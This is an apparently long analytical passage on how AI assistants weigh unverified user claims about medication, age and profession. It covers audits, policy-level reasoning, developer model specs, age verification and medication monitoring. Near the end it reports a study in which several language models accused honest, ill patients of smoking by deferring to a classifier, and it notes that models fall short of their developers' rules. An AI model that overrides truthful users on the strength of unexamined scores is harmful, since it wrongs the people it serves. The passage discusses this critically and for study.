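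The audits probably understated the difference, since income that nobody else records is also harder for an auditor to find. The comparison is imperfect because people with a lot of self-reported income, such as the self-employed, may differ from employees in other ways. But the pattern supports the suggestion in the paper's title that many people who do not cheat are unable to. Their accurate tax returns do not show how they would report income that nobody else could see.

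For an AI system, the nearest equivalent to an employer's report is a record from a source with no stake in the answer, such as a pharmacy's refill data or a backup program's log. If an operator can obtain such a record with the user's permission, the record may improve accuracy more than the threat of an occasional audit. It also helps catch honest mistakes, which no penalty can deter.

Random checks have another use even when nobody pays a penalty: they let an operator estimate *p*. Checks that follow up suspicious reports cannot do this, because suspicious reports are not typical. The operator also has to correct for errors in the check. If a check with d = 0.9 and f = 0.1 flags 140 of 1,000 randomly chosen reports, the share of false reports is not 14% but

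(0.14 − 0.10) / (0.90 − 0.10) = 5%.

A hosting company could run restore tests on a random sample of the backups its customers describe as complete, and use the results to decide when its agents should test a backup before a migration.

### Where audits do not suit an assistant and its user

Audits suit cases where a false report benefits the person making it and harms someone else, and where the operator can impose a fair penalty. False refund claims may meet these conditions, but much of what people tell an assistant does not.

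An assistant can penalize a false report mainly by withdrawing its help, which could hurt a patient more than the false report did. The threat of losing help can also make reports less accurate, as an unfounded fear of dismissal did in VOICE. People would have more reason to hide missed doses if an assistant really did restrict them after a failed check. A dishonest user might also escape the penalty by opening a new account.

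Audits after the event are also a poor defence against rare, irreversible losses. Testing a fifth of the backups may keep customers careful on average, but it doesn't help a customer if an agent has already overwritten their only working copy, relying on an untested backup. If L is large enough to justify a test under the checking rule, the agent should run the test every time, before it acts. For some reports, such as a claim to be in pain, an auditor has nothing to examine.

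The woman with high blood pressure is asking about her own treatment and would suffer most from a mistake, so an assistant has no reason to try to catch her out. It can explain that missed doses are common and would change the advice, ask how the past month has gone, and suggest that she and her doctor consider a test for her current medicines before adding a fourth.

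## Claims about age, identity and profession

Most false self-reports about age or profession, such as "I'm 34" or "I'm a nurse", are deliberate, because few people are mistaken about whether they are adults or nurses, although a student or a retired nurse may use the word loosely. How often people make such false claims depends on what they stand to gain. Research on how accurately patients report taking their medicine is therefore little help in estimating how often these claims are true, since patients also make honest mistakes, such as forgetting doses or misjudging percentages.

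People can gain a lot by lying about their age, identity or profession, because an assistant may discuss drug doses, software flaws or sexual material with some people and not with others. The same answer can do serious harm if the wrong person gets it. Typing a false claim takes no effort, so this is the same cheap-talk problem as with Sally, who claims high ability whatever her real ability is. Unlike in Sally's case, a passport or a professional register could settle most of these claims if the assistant could see it.

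Claims that reduce the speaker's access are more believable. A user who says she is 15 usually loses features and gains nothing, so her statement deserves much more weight than a statement that she is 34. For a similar reason, patients who admitted missing doses were more believable than those who denied it.

### One answer for everyone who sends the message

A pharmacist who gets a phone call from a self-described nurse can judge that particular caller, but a model that serves millions of people receives nearly the same message from many senders and will treat them all in nearly the same way. Its response is in effect a policy, so it should be the one that works best across everyone who would plausibly send that message. Anthropic recommends this approach in the constitution it published for its Claude models in January 2026.

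Suppose 1,000 people write, "I'm a nurse. At what dose does this painkiller become dangerous?" The assistant could refuse, or it could give a leaflet answer with the maximum recommended dose, the warning signs of an overdose and a poisons line number. It could also give a full answer with the toxic thresholds a hospital would use. The table scores both answers relative to refusing, which counts as zero. All the figures are invented.

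| Sender | Number | Full answer, per person | Leaflet answer, per person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nurse with a work question | 700 | +10 | +7 |
| Not a nurse, harmless reason | 280 | +5 | +5 |
| Intends to harm themselves or someone else | 20 | −400 | −20 |
| Total for all 1,000 | | +400 | +5,900 |

The leaflet answer is best, even though 98% of the senders are harmless and most are telling the truth. With these scores, the full answer would be best only if fewer than about six senders in 1,000 meant harm. Refusing is the worst of the three options because, for every 1,000 senders, it denies help to 980 harmless people in order to withhold a leaflet from the 20 who mean harm.

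The 280 harmless impostors hardly matter. They lied about their job, perhaps to get a quicker answer, but the full answer does them no harm. The assistant needs to know how many senders are dangerous, and the number who are really nurses is only a rough guide to that.

The setting can change the result. If a hospital offers the same model to its nurses behind a staff login, perhaps only one sender in 1,000 is in danger. The full answer then scores 9,590 and the leaflet answer 6,973.

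The policy also affects who sends the message. Once people learn that "I'm a nurse" gets the full answer, some who would have asked without saying it will add it. If 30 more people who intend harm do so, the full answer's total falls from +400 to −11,600. An assistant that judged each message separately, using last month's share of dishonest senders, would miss this change.

Because the thresholds are in textbooks, giving them does less harm but also less good, since the nurse can look them up too. If both shrink by the same proportion, the ranking stays the same. A common objection is that withholding published thresholds achieves nothing, but their availability favours the full answer only if dangerous senders would find the information more easily than nurses would. The reverse seems more likely for a person acting on impulse.

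A harder problem is that nobody knows the real share of senders with each intention, because operators see only the messages. A few more or fewer dangerous people can reverse the result. The method is most useful when one response comes out best across a wide range of guesses, as the leaflet answer does here.

It also explains why an AI system should refuse some requests whatever the sender claims. Suppose one in a million people who ask about a dangerous pathogen would use the answer to do 10 million units of harm, while each of the others would gain 5 units. For every million senders, the benefits total about 5 million units, half the harm, so refusing is better even though almost every sender is honest.

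### What OpenAI tells its models

OpenAI's Model Spec is a public document that sets out how its models should behave. *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, which announced the current version on 29 October 2026, explains that models need good judgement in situations their instructions do not explicitly address.

The new version of OpenAI's Model Spec includes a section on using context such as memories, files and earlier conversations. According to KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026), it tells models to distinguish what a user said from what the model inferred. This matters for claims about profession, because "she said she was a nurse" can easily become "she is a nurse" by the next conversation. Models should also state their assumption or ask when something is unclear or sensitive, or where a mistake would have serious consequences.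 In one example, an agent pays bills automatically but checks with the user if the bank details have changed.

New bank details on an invoice are in effect an identity claim, since whoever sent them is claiming to be the supplier. Asking the user is sensible, but she may have seen only the invoice the agent saw. She would learn more by phoning the supplier on a number she already had.

OpenAI's revision of its Model Spec seems to have changed little about how to treat unverified claims about the user. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared the two versions and judged them philosophically and practically similar. He found that the most serious prohibitions were unchanged and that the order of authority was fundamentally the same, with OpenAI's rules outranking those of developers, which outrank those of users.

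In the October 2025 version, OpenAI (2025) told models to assume good intentions when a request was ambiguous. If a user said he ran a small shop and asked about common shoplifting methods, the model should list them without detailed instructions for carrying them out. Such a list helps a real shopkeeper and gives a thief little that he could not have guessed.

The 2025 Spec prohibited detailed instructions that could cause serious harm, such as a recipe for methamphetamine, even for a good cause. A chemist would get the same refusal as a drug dealer. The Spec's clearest example of reasoning by policy was a 41-year-old father who asked the model to change his mind about a candidate. The Spec told the model to offer general arguments but not ones tailored to him, because otherwise "anyone can circumvent the policy by pretending" to be the person they wanted to manipulate.

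The 2025 text treated admissions differently. Mentioning a bomb was no reason to refuse, so a user could get the volume of a spherical bomb if he neither suggested that he meant to build it nor asked for steps to do so. He could not get the answer if he said he wanted to build the bomb and buy enough explosives. An AI system could therefore refuse otherwise available help because a user stated a bad intention, but it could not provide a dangerous recipe because he stated a good one. This is reasonable when users have a motive to look harmless.

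The same version prohibited models from asking users about their intentions in order to decide whether to refuse. Although models are also advised to ask when in doubt, the question "Do you intend to build it?" would achieve very little. Nearly everyone would answer no, including people who did intend to, so the answer would have a likelihood ratio close to 1. A question about the task can still be useful. If the self-described nurse says whether she is treating a patient now or preparing a lesson, the assistant can give a more relevant answer without treating her reply as proof.

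Mowshowitz criticises the examples added in 2026 because many have obvious answers and so give little guidance on difficult cases. The nurse case would be a better test because several of the Spec's aims conflict there.

Models also do not always follow their developers' written rules. KIberblick quotes OpenAI's acknowledgement that its models in use "do not yet fully reflect the Model Spec". *SpecEval* (2025) tested 16 models against their developers' published rules and found compliance gaps of up to 20%. Those models are now old, and the figure covers rules of every kind, so it does not measure how often current models accept a user's false claim about their profession.

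Anthropic's constitution puts more weight on the model's judgement. It allows Claude to give more latitude on questions about maximum doses when there is good evidence that the user is a doctor, while remembering that people pose as professionals to get around restrictions. Mowshowitz draws the same general contrast between OpenAI's rules of action and Anthropic's emphasis on character. Judgement can adapt better to settings such as a hospital's staff tool, but a fixed rule applies no matter what an impostor says.

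### How companies establish age

The simplest way to check a user's age is to ask for a date of birth when they open an account, but children who want the adult version can enter a false one. According to OpenAI's *Our approach to age prediction* (2026), teenagers who give an age under 18 at sign-up automatically get extra safeguards.

In January 2026, OpenAI began predicting which ChatGPT accounts belong to people under 18. It bases the prediction on how long the account has existed, when its owner is active, how they use it over time and the age they gave. If OpenAI is still unsure, it applies the under-18 version, which adults can leave by verifying their age.

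The consequences depend on the base rate. Suppose 100,000 of a service's million accounts belong to minors. The table compares two settings of a hypothetical age predictor.

| | Balanced setting | Cautious setting |
|---|---|---|
| Share of minors it flags | 90% | 97% |
| Share of adults it flags | 5% | 15% |
| Minors it misses | 10,000 | 3,000 |
| Adults it flags | 45,000 | 135,000 |
| Adults among all flagged accounts | 33% | 58% |

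With the cautious setting, most of the people in the under-18 version would be adults. The setting may still be the right choice if the restrictions are mild and adults can appeal easily, but a company that published only the 97% figure would mislead the public. Outsiders need both error rates and the share of minors to calculate how many people the system misclassifies.

Adults who appeal can typically take a selfie or show an identity document. Software then estimates the person's age from the face or reads the date of birth. In 2024 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology tested six age-estimation programs. On visa photographs, the best average error was 3.1 years, down from 4.3 years in the institute's 2014 test. Errors were usually larger for women's faces.

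An average error of about three years causes trouble close to the limit. If the errors follow a normal curve centred on the true age, their standard deviation is about 3.9 years. Someone who has just turned 17 would then have about a 40% chance of looking 18 or older to the software. Requiring an estimated age of at least 25 cuts that chance to 2%, but about 78% of 22-year-olds would fail too, along with 10% of 30-year-olds. These people would have to show a document. (Real errors differ by age group and program, so this is only a rough guide.)

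A document gives an exact date of birth, but the company still has to match the document to the person holding the phone, and that person may later give the phone to a younger brother. Minors whom the system flagged correctly also appeal, so a company that counts every successful appeal as a corrected mistake will overestimate how many adults it wrongly flagged.

When an AI system correctly identifies a user as a teenager, how well that protects the user depends on the safeguards in the version they then get. In August 2026, OpenAI launched ChatGPT for Teens, a separate version for people aged 13 to 17. Slashdot's *OpenAI Faces Safety Scrutiny After Introducing 'ChatGPT For Teens'* (2026) describes stronger protections around suicide, self-harm and romantic or sexual chats. *Child safety group calls ChatGPT for Teens an unacceptable risk* (Bonifacic, 2026) reports that by October the child-safety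 group Common Sense Media had tested it and found failures in five key areas. ABC News' *Some guardrails on ChatGPT for Teens don't work as promised* (2026) also reports that some safeguards did not work as intended.

Anthropic bars people under 18 from its own Claude app and asks users to confirm that they are adults when they open an account. It has also been working on a new way to identify and remove younger users, according to Roth's *OpenAI and Anthropic will start predicting when users are underage*. Since 2024, Anthropic has let other companies build products for minors on its models if they add safeguards such as age checks.

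A 16-year-old who tells ChatGPT her age loses some features, while one who tells Claude can lose her account. Like the women in VOICE who feared dismissal, a teenager who fears losing her account will probably be less candid than one who expects to lose only some features. Anthropic may still have good reasons to exclude minors, but it should expect to learn less from what they say about their age.

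### Access for verified professionals

Some professionals need answers that a general assistant should not give to everyone. A security tester may need working code that exploits a flaw, and a biologist may need help with a dangerous virus to develop a vaccine. A few sentences in a chat are poor evidence that a user does either job, so developers have begun to verify these users before the conversation starts.

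OpenAI announced a special access programme for life scientists with GPT-5 in August 2025, offering vetted customers in fields such as biodefence a less restricted version of the model. In February 2026 it introduced Trusted Access for Cyber, which let security professionals verify their identity and companies apply on behalf of their teams. This programme still prohibited uses such as stealing data and deploying malware.

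Checks of this kind change who is asking, as the hospital's staff login did for the nurse's question. They also make penalties effective. A person who has proved her identity and loses her account cannot easily return under a new name, as an anonymous user can, and she may also risk her job or prosecution. By the formula for random audits, a larger penalty lets the operator deter misuse while reviewing fewer conversations.

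Vetting may still not be enough when the possible harm is extreme. Suppose a programme admits 5,000 biologists, each of whom gains 50 units from fuller answers, and that one act of misuse would cause 10 million units of harm. The total benefit is 250,000 units, so the programme is worthwhile only if the chance that at least one member misuses it is below 2.5%, or about one in 200,000 per member. No background check can establish odds that small, and a criminal could also steal an honest member's login. A developer might instead grant vetted members access to particular projects or kinds of question, rather than removing all restrictions for them.

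The model also needs a reliable way to learn that someone has passed the check. If users could just type "I have verified access", the programme would achieve nothing. The 2025 Model Spec had a suitable channel, the system message, which only OpenAI could write and which could vary the rules by user characteristics such as age. Similarly, in the customer-support experiment by Basta and colleagues, most models kept to a clear rule when the system confirmed the user's code.

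### Proving one fact and hiding the rest

To prove that she is a nurse, a user could upload her licence, but it would also show her name and perhaps her date of birth and registration number. A *selective-disclosure credential* lets her prove one attribute and keep the others private. Mobile driving licences that follow the international standard ISO/IEC 18013-5 use this approach. For a nurse, it could work as follows:

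1. The nursing board lists her attributes separately, such as "name", "date of birth", "over 18: yes" and "licence: current".
2. It adds a long random number, called a salt, to each attribute and runs the result through a hash function. This produces a short fingerprint that nobody can feasibly turn back into the original.
3. The board signs the list of fingerprints with its private cryptographic key and sends the credential to her phone.
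4. When an AI service asks for proof of a licence, her phone sends the signed list, the attribute "licence: current" and the salt for that attribute.
5. The service recalculates the fingerprint, checks that it is on the list, and uses the board's public key to check the signature.

The service learns that the board has certified a current licence, but it receives her name and date of birth only as salted hashes, which it can't read. Without the salts, the service could hash all of the about 36,500 possible birth dates in a century in a fraction of a second and see which one matched.

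Someone could copy the credential, so the board can tie it to a second private key that never leaves the nurse's phone. The service sends a new random number each time, and the phone signs it with that key. Someone who copies the credential to another phone can't sign the number because they don't have the key. The board also needs a way to end the credential if she loses her licence, such as a short expiry date.

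This design still lets services track her. If she shows the same signed list to two companies, they can tell they are dealing with the same person. Her phone could avoid this by holding a batch of credentials and using each one once. A more elaborate method, the *zero-knowledge proof*, lets her phone prove that it holds a valid signature on a suitable attribute without showing the signature. It can also prove that her date of birth falls before a certain day without revealing the date of birth itself.

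None of these methods can prove a user's intention, because no nursing board or passport office records it. A valid credential shows that an issuer certified an attribute and that someone is using the holder's phone. That person may be a nurse's teenage son, and even the nurse herself may want the thresholds for a patient, for a lecture or for her own use.

A licence therefore helps only to the extent that licensed people are less likely to misuse the answer. For a question about toxic doses, that lower risk may justify a full answer by default, but the assistant still has to pay attention to the rest of the conversation. If a nurse with a verified licence asks about overdose thresholds and mentions that she can't see a reason to go on, the assistant should respond to her distress and withhold the figures.

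## What intrusive checking costs the people checked

A nurse can prove in a few seconds that she holds a current licence. Proving that a woman with high blood pressure takes her three tablets every day is much more intrusive, because somebody or something has to watch her swallow them. Clinics have watched tuberculosis patients take their medicine for decades, so there is good evidence on what this achieves and how patients feel about it.

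### Watching patients take their medicine

Tuberculosis treatment lasts at least six months, and patients who stop early can relapse, infect others or develop drug-resistant disease. In *directly observed treatment*, a health worker, volunteer or relative watches the patient swallow each dose and records it. In *video-observed treatment*, patients use a phone to film themselves taking each dose. A newer method uses a tablet containing a sensor about a millimetre wide. After the patient swallows it, the sensor signals a patch on their torso, which sends the time of the dose to a phone.

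Watching tuberculosis patients take their medicine has helped less than its supporters hoped. *Directly observed therapy for treating tuberculosis* (Karumbi and Garner, 2015) reviews eleven randomised trials with 5,662 participants. In the five that compared cure rates in watched and unwatched patients, watched patients were 1.08 times as likely to be cured (95% confidence interval 0.91 to 1.27). Watched patients were also 1.07 times as likely to complete treatment (0.96 to 1.19).

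Watching tuberculosis patients take their tablets seemed to help only when the unwatched patients saw clinic staff just once a month, not when they visited every week or two. Each of these comparisons rests on one or two trials, but they suggest that contact with staff matters more than being watched. *Does directly observed therapy improve tuberculosis treatment?* points out that observational studies are more favourable to watching. However, the patients whom clinics choose to watch may differ from the rest.

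A watcher can also confirm a dose only if the patient turns up for it. *Smartphone-enabled video-observed versus directly observed treatment for tuberculosis* (Story, Aldridge and colleagues, 2019) reports a trial that randomly assigned 226 patients at 22 English clinics to one method or the other. Only 49% of the in-person group completed at least a week of observation, compared with 90% of the video group. Over two months, 31% of the in-person group and 70% of the video group completed at least 80% of their scheduled observations.

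Among patients who got through the first week, the figures were much closer, at 63% and 77%. They were closer still (63% and 67%) when the researchers stopped counting videos that a technical fault had made unviewable. Video's main advantage was therefore that patients were more willing to start. The trial found no significant difference in laboratory cultures at two months, treatment completion or hospital admissions.

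Browne, Umlauf and colleagues (2019), in *Wirelessly observed therapy compared to directly observed therapy*, found that the sensor pill detected 680 of 685 doses that a health worker also saw. They then randomly assigned 61 Californian patients to the sensor or to visits from health workers. The sensor confirmed 93% of doses and the visits 63%, mostly because health workers did not come at weekends. Excluding weekends, public holidays and doses that doctors had withheld, the figures were 95.6% and 92.7%, a difference that could be due to chance. The trial did not measure whether patients were cured. According to PBS's *FDA approves sensor to track if patients take their medication*, US regulators approved the first drug with a built-in sensor, a version of the schizophrenia drug Abilify, in 2017. At the time, nobody had shown that the sensor made patients take the drug more reliably.

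Milder forms of monitoring have a similar record. In *Effect of electronic adherence monitoring on adherence and outcomes in chronic conditions*, Chan, Foot and colleagues (2022) reviewed 47 trials of devices such as bottle caps and inhaler sensors. Monitored patients took their medicine considerably more reliably, but only when the monitor came with reminders or support from a professional. The gains in health were small and uncertain. In people with hypertension, for example, systolic blood pressure was 2.2 points lower with monitoring, with a confidence interval from 7.0 lower to 2.6 higher.

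Mohamed, Zary and colleagues (2025), in *The impact of digital adherence technologies on treatment outcomes*, pooled studies of digital support for tuberculosis patients, from text reminders to sensor pills. In the randomised trials, digital methods multiplied the odds of successful treatment by 1.14 (0.99 to 1.30). They also multiplied the odds of death by 1.34 (1.18 to 1.53), which nobody has fully explained. For one method, in which patients phone a number hidden behind each tablet, Mohamed and colleagues suggest that patients may have had too little supervision, or that clinics may have recorded more deaths because they lost track of fewer people.

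These results matter when deciding whether to check, because a sensor can catch nearly every missed dose and still prevent very little harm if nobody helps patients with whatever made them miss doses.

### Privacy and candour

Every participant in the trial by Browne and colleagues preferred the sensor to in-person observation. But they had all agreed to wear a patch to join, and the alternative was visits from a health worker five days a week, so their preference is weak evidence about whether patients would rather have neither.

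Patients' opinions of monitoring devices are more mixed in the wider literature. In the review by Chan and colleagues, they were mainly negative in four of the nine studies that reported them. Some patients felt that the device ran their lives. One device for people with HIV was so large and loud that it prompted unwelcome questions and could have revealed the diagnosis. But 99% of patients whose bottle had a button to silence the alarm said they would use it again. Patients were more positive about discussing their records with a health professional than about the devices.

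A check can reveal more than it was meant to. A video of someone taking a tablet may show her kitchen and whoever else is in it, and the patch that detects sensor pills can record other physiological data. Other people can also use records for their own purposes. *The doctor will polygraph you now* (Anibal, Gunkel and colleagues, 2024) describes software that analysed recorded phone calls to find smokers among people applying for life insurance.

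People who expect a check to hurt them may say less or stay away. The evidence for this is mostly indirect. In 2018 Andrea Gurmankin Levy and colleagues published two online surveys of about 4,500 American adults in total. In one, 61% said they had withheld relevant information from a clinician, and in the other 81% did. The most common reason was not wanting to be judged or lectured, but the surveys included no questions about checking. Sarah Roberts and Amani Nuru-Jeter provided more direct evidence in 2010, when they interviewed women in California about drug screening in pregnancy. Some women avoided prenatal care because they feared that a positive result would bring in child protection services.

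Video observation seems to have had the opposite effect. In three trials pooled by Mohamed and colleagues, patients observed by video had 1.9 times the odds of reporting side effects (1.27 to 2.84), though many of these programmes invited patients to mention side effects in their videos. People's candour probably depends more on what they expect to happen next than on the check itself. A tuberculosis patient who reports nausea can expect help, while a pregnant woman who tests positive may expect to lose her child.

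### Motivation

Checking may also make people less willing to do the right thing unprompted. The best-known evidence is an experiment in *The Hidden Costs of Control*, a 2006 paper by the economists Armin Falk and Michael Kosfeld. One player had 120 points and could give any number of them to a second player, who received double the amount given. Before the first player chose, the second could set a minimum or leave the choice free.

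When the minimum was 10 points, players gave 23.0 on average if the other player left them free and 17.5 if the other player imposed the minimum. With a minimum of 5, the averages were 25.1 and 12.2. With a minimum of 20, the averages were nearly equal, because the rule forced players to give about as much as they would have chosen to give. Many players said they saw control as a sign of distrust. They gave more when the experimenters set the minimum than when the other player chose to impose it, so they seem to have objected partly to the other player's decision to control them.

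The effect has not replicated well. Anthony Ziegelmeyer, Katrin Schmelz and Matteo Ploner repeated the low and medium versions four times with 476 students and reported in 2012 that the hidden costs were usually too small to cancel the benefit of control. Schmelz later found a related pattern in a German survey from the first months of the Covid pandemic. People were less willing to accept vaccination or a contact-tracing app if the government enforced it, especially if they distrusted public institutions.

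Taking a tablet also differs from giving points to a stranger because the patient herself benefits. If monitoring damaged patients' own motivation, those who had been monitored should do worse than others once it stopped. In a heart failure trial that Chan and colleagues reviewed, patients in a monitored programme took 79% of their doses and patients in usual care took 68%. In the three months after the programme ended, the figures were 71% and 67%. The benefit mostly disappeared, but the monitored patients did not fall below the others. The evidence that checking reduces patients' motivation is therefore weaker than the popularity of Falk and Kosfeld's experiment might suggest, though the effect remains plausible.

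### Who bears the burden

English guidance recommends observed treatment for people with complicated disease or a history of homelessness, imprisonment, or drug or alcohol problems. The medical reason for including people with these histories is that they are at higher risk of stopping treatment, but they may also find daily appointments hardest to keep. Browne and colleagues note that patients may have to miss work, travel, or leave children or elderly relatives to attend a clinic. A trial in Pakistan, cited by Karumbi and Garner, found that observation at a health facility cost $310, compared with $164 for patients who supervised themselves.

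Technology removes some of these burdens and adds others. Video checks saved patients the journey, but Story and colleagues had to exclude people who had nowhere to charge a phone. A sensor patch caused itching or a rash in about one patient in ten.

Errors can also affect some groups more than others. Suppose an insurer uses software to identify smokers by their voices. Smoking can make a voice rough, but so can asthma, throat surgery or laryngeal cancer. The software may be accurate on average and still repeatedly misidentify the same small group of ill people as smokers when they have truthfully said they don't smoke.

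### When most of the people flagged are honest

Suppose 1,000 people report that they took all their medicine, and 150 of them are wrong. A detector correctly classifies 80% of the accurate reports and 80% of the wrong ones.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Report was false | 120 | 30 | 150 |
| Report was true | 170 | 680 | 850 |
| Total | 290 | 710 | 1,000 |

Of the 290 people the detector flags, 170 (59%) told the truth, because honest people far outnumber dishonest ones. If only 50 of the 1,000 reports were false, 83% of the people flagged would be honest. For honest people to make up less than 10% of those flagged in the original group, a detector that still caught 80% of false reports would have to clear at least 98.4% of honest people.

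Repeated checks make this worse. If the detector's errors were independent from week to week, an honest person would have an 89% chance of at least one false flag in ten weeks. If the errors came from something lasting, such as a hoarse voice, the detector would flag fewer honest people, but it would flag them nearly every week.

An AI system that flags statements as false can make people much readier to accuse. In 2024 Alicia von Schenk, Nils Köbis and colleagues published an experiment in which people judged written statements about weekend plans, half of them false. The researchers had trained a language model that classified about 67% of the statements correctly. Without its help, participants called only about a fifth of the statements false. When the researchers showed them that the model had judged a statement false, they called it false more than a third of the time.

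Other participants could choose whether to see the verdict, and about a third did. Of those who saw a verdict of "false", about 85% made the accusation. They may already have been more suspicious, so the verdict may not explain the whole difference. Most people's reluctance to call someone a liar protects honest speakers, so a tool that overcomes it needs to be much more accurate than this one. If 15% of statements were false and the tool correctly judged 67% of the true statements and 67% of the false ones, 74% of the people it flagged would be honest.

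A score can also mislead even when the data behind it are correct. In July 2020 an American hospital discharged a woman named Kathryn while she was still unwell, and a staff member told her that some risk scores in her chart were very high. The scores came from a system that looks for signs of opioid misuse in prescription records. As *WIRED* reported in 2021, Kathryn eventually worked out that her scores reflected medicines that vets had prescribed for her two dogs under her name.

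The philosopher Giorgia Pozzi argues in a BMJ blog post that doctors have no good grounds for judging patients' credibility by such scores. The scores may rest on spurious correlations, and doctors may trust a machine's output over a patient's account without reason to think it more reliable. Her conclusion seems too strong for a score with a known record, which could be evidence like any other. But a doctor who does not know a score's error rates or inputs cannot tell how much weight it deserves.

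### Disbelief as a wrong in itself

Kathryn lost medical care, but many people would say the hospital also wronged her simply by not believing her. In her 2007 book *Epistemic Injustice*, the philosopher Miranda Fricker (not the Elizabeth Fricker who defends local reductionism) called one form of this wrong *testimonial injustice*, in which a listener gives a speaker less credibility than she deserves because of a prejudice about the kind of person she is. Fricker's main example is Tom Robinson in *To Kill a Mockingbird*, a Black man whose truthful evidence an all-white jury refuses to believe. Besides convicting him, the jury wrongs him by treating him as someone who cannot be a source of knowledge.

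An honest mistake does not count as testimonial injustice on this account. An assistant that gives every patient with apparently resistant hypertension the same 38% chance of having missed doses, despite her report, is using evidence about such reports and need not be prejudiced. Raising the figure because a patient was poor or Black would be different. Some philosophers, including Rima Basu, think that judging a person by her group can wrong her even when the statistics are right. That dispute would have mattered little in practice in the VOICE trial, since age and education did not predict which women over-reported.

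In her 1979 essay *What Is It to Believe Someone?*, Elizabeth Anscombe wrote that not being believed is insulting and sometimes injurious. She also distinguished believing a person from believing what the person says. Suppose a patient wants to deceive her doctor about how many tablets she has left, but has miscounted and accidentally gives the right number. A doctor who knew all this could infer the right number from her answer without believing *her*.

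Richard Moran developed this idea in *Getting Told and Being Believed* (2005). He argued that someone who tells you something offers you her assurance and takes responsibility for its truth. If you treat her words only as evidence, like a thermometer reading, you have not accepted that assurance. This is a serious objection to the approach in the previous sections. An assistant that hears "I took every dose" and multiplies the odds by 1.6 is treating the woman's statement much like a thermometer reading.

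But people cannot vouch for doses they have forgotten missing. The woman can assure an assistant that she is sincere and has tried to remember, and the assistant can accept that completely while still allowing for errors of memory. It then need not suggest that she is lying, and it can truthfully say that many people miss doses without noticing. This answer does not cover cases like VOICE, where most false reports were probably deliberate. In those cases, a listener has to choose between taking people at their word and estimating the facts correctly.

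Doubt can also spread through written records. In 2021 Mary Catherine Beach and colleagues published an analysis of 9,251 notes about 3,374 patients at an American clinic. They counted quotation marks and words such as "claims" and "insists", all of which can imply that the writer does not believe the patient. The odds that a note contained such a word were 25% higher for Black patients than for white patients, and the odds of a quotation were 48% higher. Only quotations were more common in notes about women than in notes about men. A quotation may just preserve a patient's own words, so these counts are an imperfect measure of disbelief.

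Doubting language in a patient's notes can affect their care. Anna Goddu and colleagues (2018) gave 413 medical students and trainee doctors one of two notes about the same imaginary patient, a man in severe pain from sickle cell disease. Those who read a note with doubting and stigmatising language thought worse of him and chose less aggressive pain treatment. If an AI system writes "suspected non-adherence" in a record because of a detector's false alarm, every later reader may doubt the patient too.

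### When believing people does the harm

A listener should still not believe everything. If the woman's doctor accepts a mistaken report and adds a fourth drug, she may one day take all four together, perhaps because a hospital nurse gives them to her, and her blood pressure could fall dangerously. She would probably not consider it respectful that her doctor had avoided an awkward question.

Relying on people's word can also harm others. In 2016 Stephen Burks and colleagues reported on American truck drivers whose employer required treatment for sleep apnoea, a disorder that causes daytime sleepiness. The treatment is a breathing machine that records its own use. Drivers who never used it had about five times as many serious preventable crashes as comparable drivers without signs of the disorder. Some of the difference may arise because drivers who neglect their treatment are careless in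 other ways, but an employer who relied on their word would still be risking the lives of other people on the road.

Danger to others justifies a check only if the check reduces the danger. Tuberculosis is infectious, so the case for watching patients take their medication has always rested partly on protecting the public from drug-resistant strains. *A Meta-Analysis of Self-Administered vs Directly Observed Therapy Effect on Microbiologic Failure* (Pasipanodya and Gumbo, 2013) found that observed treatment was no better than self-administered treatment at preventing relapse or acquired drug resistance. On that evidence, watching every patient burdens them without giving the public much extra protection.

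### AI systems that check patients' accounts

Anibal and colleagues examined what might happen if language models did this kind of checking. They generated 51 synthetic sets of voice measurements from those of 17 people who had never smoked but whose voices were badly affected by conditions such as asthma or laryngeal cancer. They then asked ten language models from 2024 whether each patient smoked, telling the models that the patient reported no history of smoking.

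In some versions, the prompt also contained the supposed output of a voice classifier, which gave a 95% probability that the patient smoked. Others added a second classifier that had supposedly examined an image of the patient's retina. The table shows how often five of the models wrongly called the patients smokers.

| Model | Voice measurements only | With voice classifier | With both classifiers |
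|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| GPT-4o | 38% | 100% | 100% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 48% | 92% | 100% |
| Qwen 2.5 | 10% | 52% | 100% |
| Mistral Large | 0% | 97% | 100% |

Telling the models about the patients' illnesses helped when they had only the voice measurements. GPT-4o's error rate, for example, fell from 38% to zero. This information made little difference when the prompt included both classifiers, and every model still contradicted at least 84% of the patients. Some models said the smoking had caused the illness.

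The prompt also contained enough information for a careful reader to doubt the voice classifier. Among English-speaking women, it had identified 68% of smokers, and 72% of the women it labeled smokers did smoke. If half the test group smoked, which fits the classifier's overall accuracy of 71%, it also flagged about 26% of non-smokers, giving a likelihood ratio of about 2.6. If 15% of women who deny smoking do smoke, being flagged should raise the probability that a woman in this group smokes to about 31%, so she is still probably telling the truth. The models apparently accepted the stated 95% without question.

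Anibal and colleagues call this tendency to favour data and the outputs of other AI systems over people "AI self-trust". Their experiment does not quite establish it, because they never attributed the same 95% to a human expert, and the models may have deferred to a confident number whatever its source. All of the patients were also honest, so a model that believed everyone would have had a perfect score. In Zhang and colleagues' study of sensors, by contrast, the user was always wrong, and the models mostly sided with the user when the sensor data were hard to read. In both studies, the models seem to have followed whichever claim was stated in plain words. The models that Anibal and colleagues tested are now two years old, and newer ones may do better.

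Their ethical argument is that checking a patient's account of her own life shows distrust, which is a reason against doing it even when the check is accurate. They conclude that anyone who wants to introduce such a system should have to show a substantial benefit to patients, not just convenience or a moderate gain in efficiency. They would allow checking in a few cases, such as to protect people from a drug that could kill them or to help patients with memory problems who ask for it.

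They also recommend that developers instruct models to prioritise what patients report. As a general rule, this would have helped the 17 people with damaged voices, but in VOICE it would have led a model to accept false reports from nearly all the women who had used no tablets.

### Conditions for acceptable checking

The costs above suggest five conditions that a check should meet.

People should know what a check measures, who will see the result and what could follow from it. A secret check takes away their chance to object, and if they discover it, they have good reason to tell the system less in future. Telling people in advance does make some checks less accurate, because a patient who has been skipping her tablets can take them on the morning of a urine test. In treatment, as opposed to research, this may not matter much, because the doctor still learns something useful if her blood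 pressure drops when she takes them.

Consent means little if a patient loses her care by refusing, or if the system treats her refusal as an admission that she lied. Honest people also refuse checks because they find them a nuisance or worry about who will see the data. Anibal and colleagues would let patients choose a conventional assessment by a clinician they trust. Checks may reasonably be required when other people's safety is at stake. For example, a truck driver may have to accept monitoring as a condition of driving, though he should still be free to choose other work.

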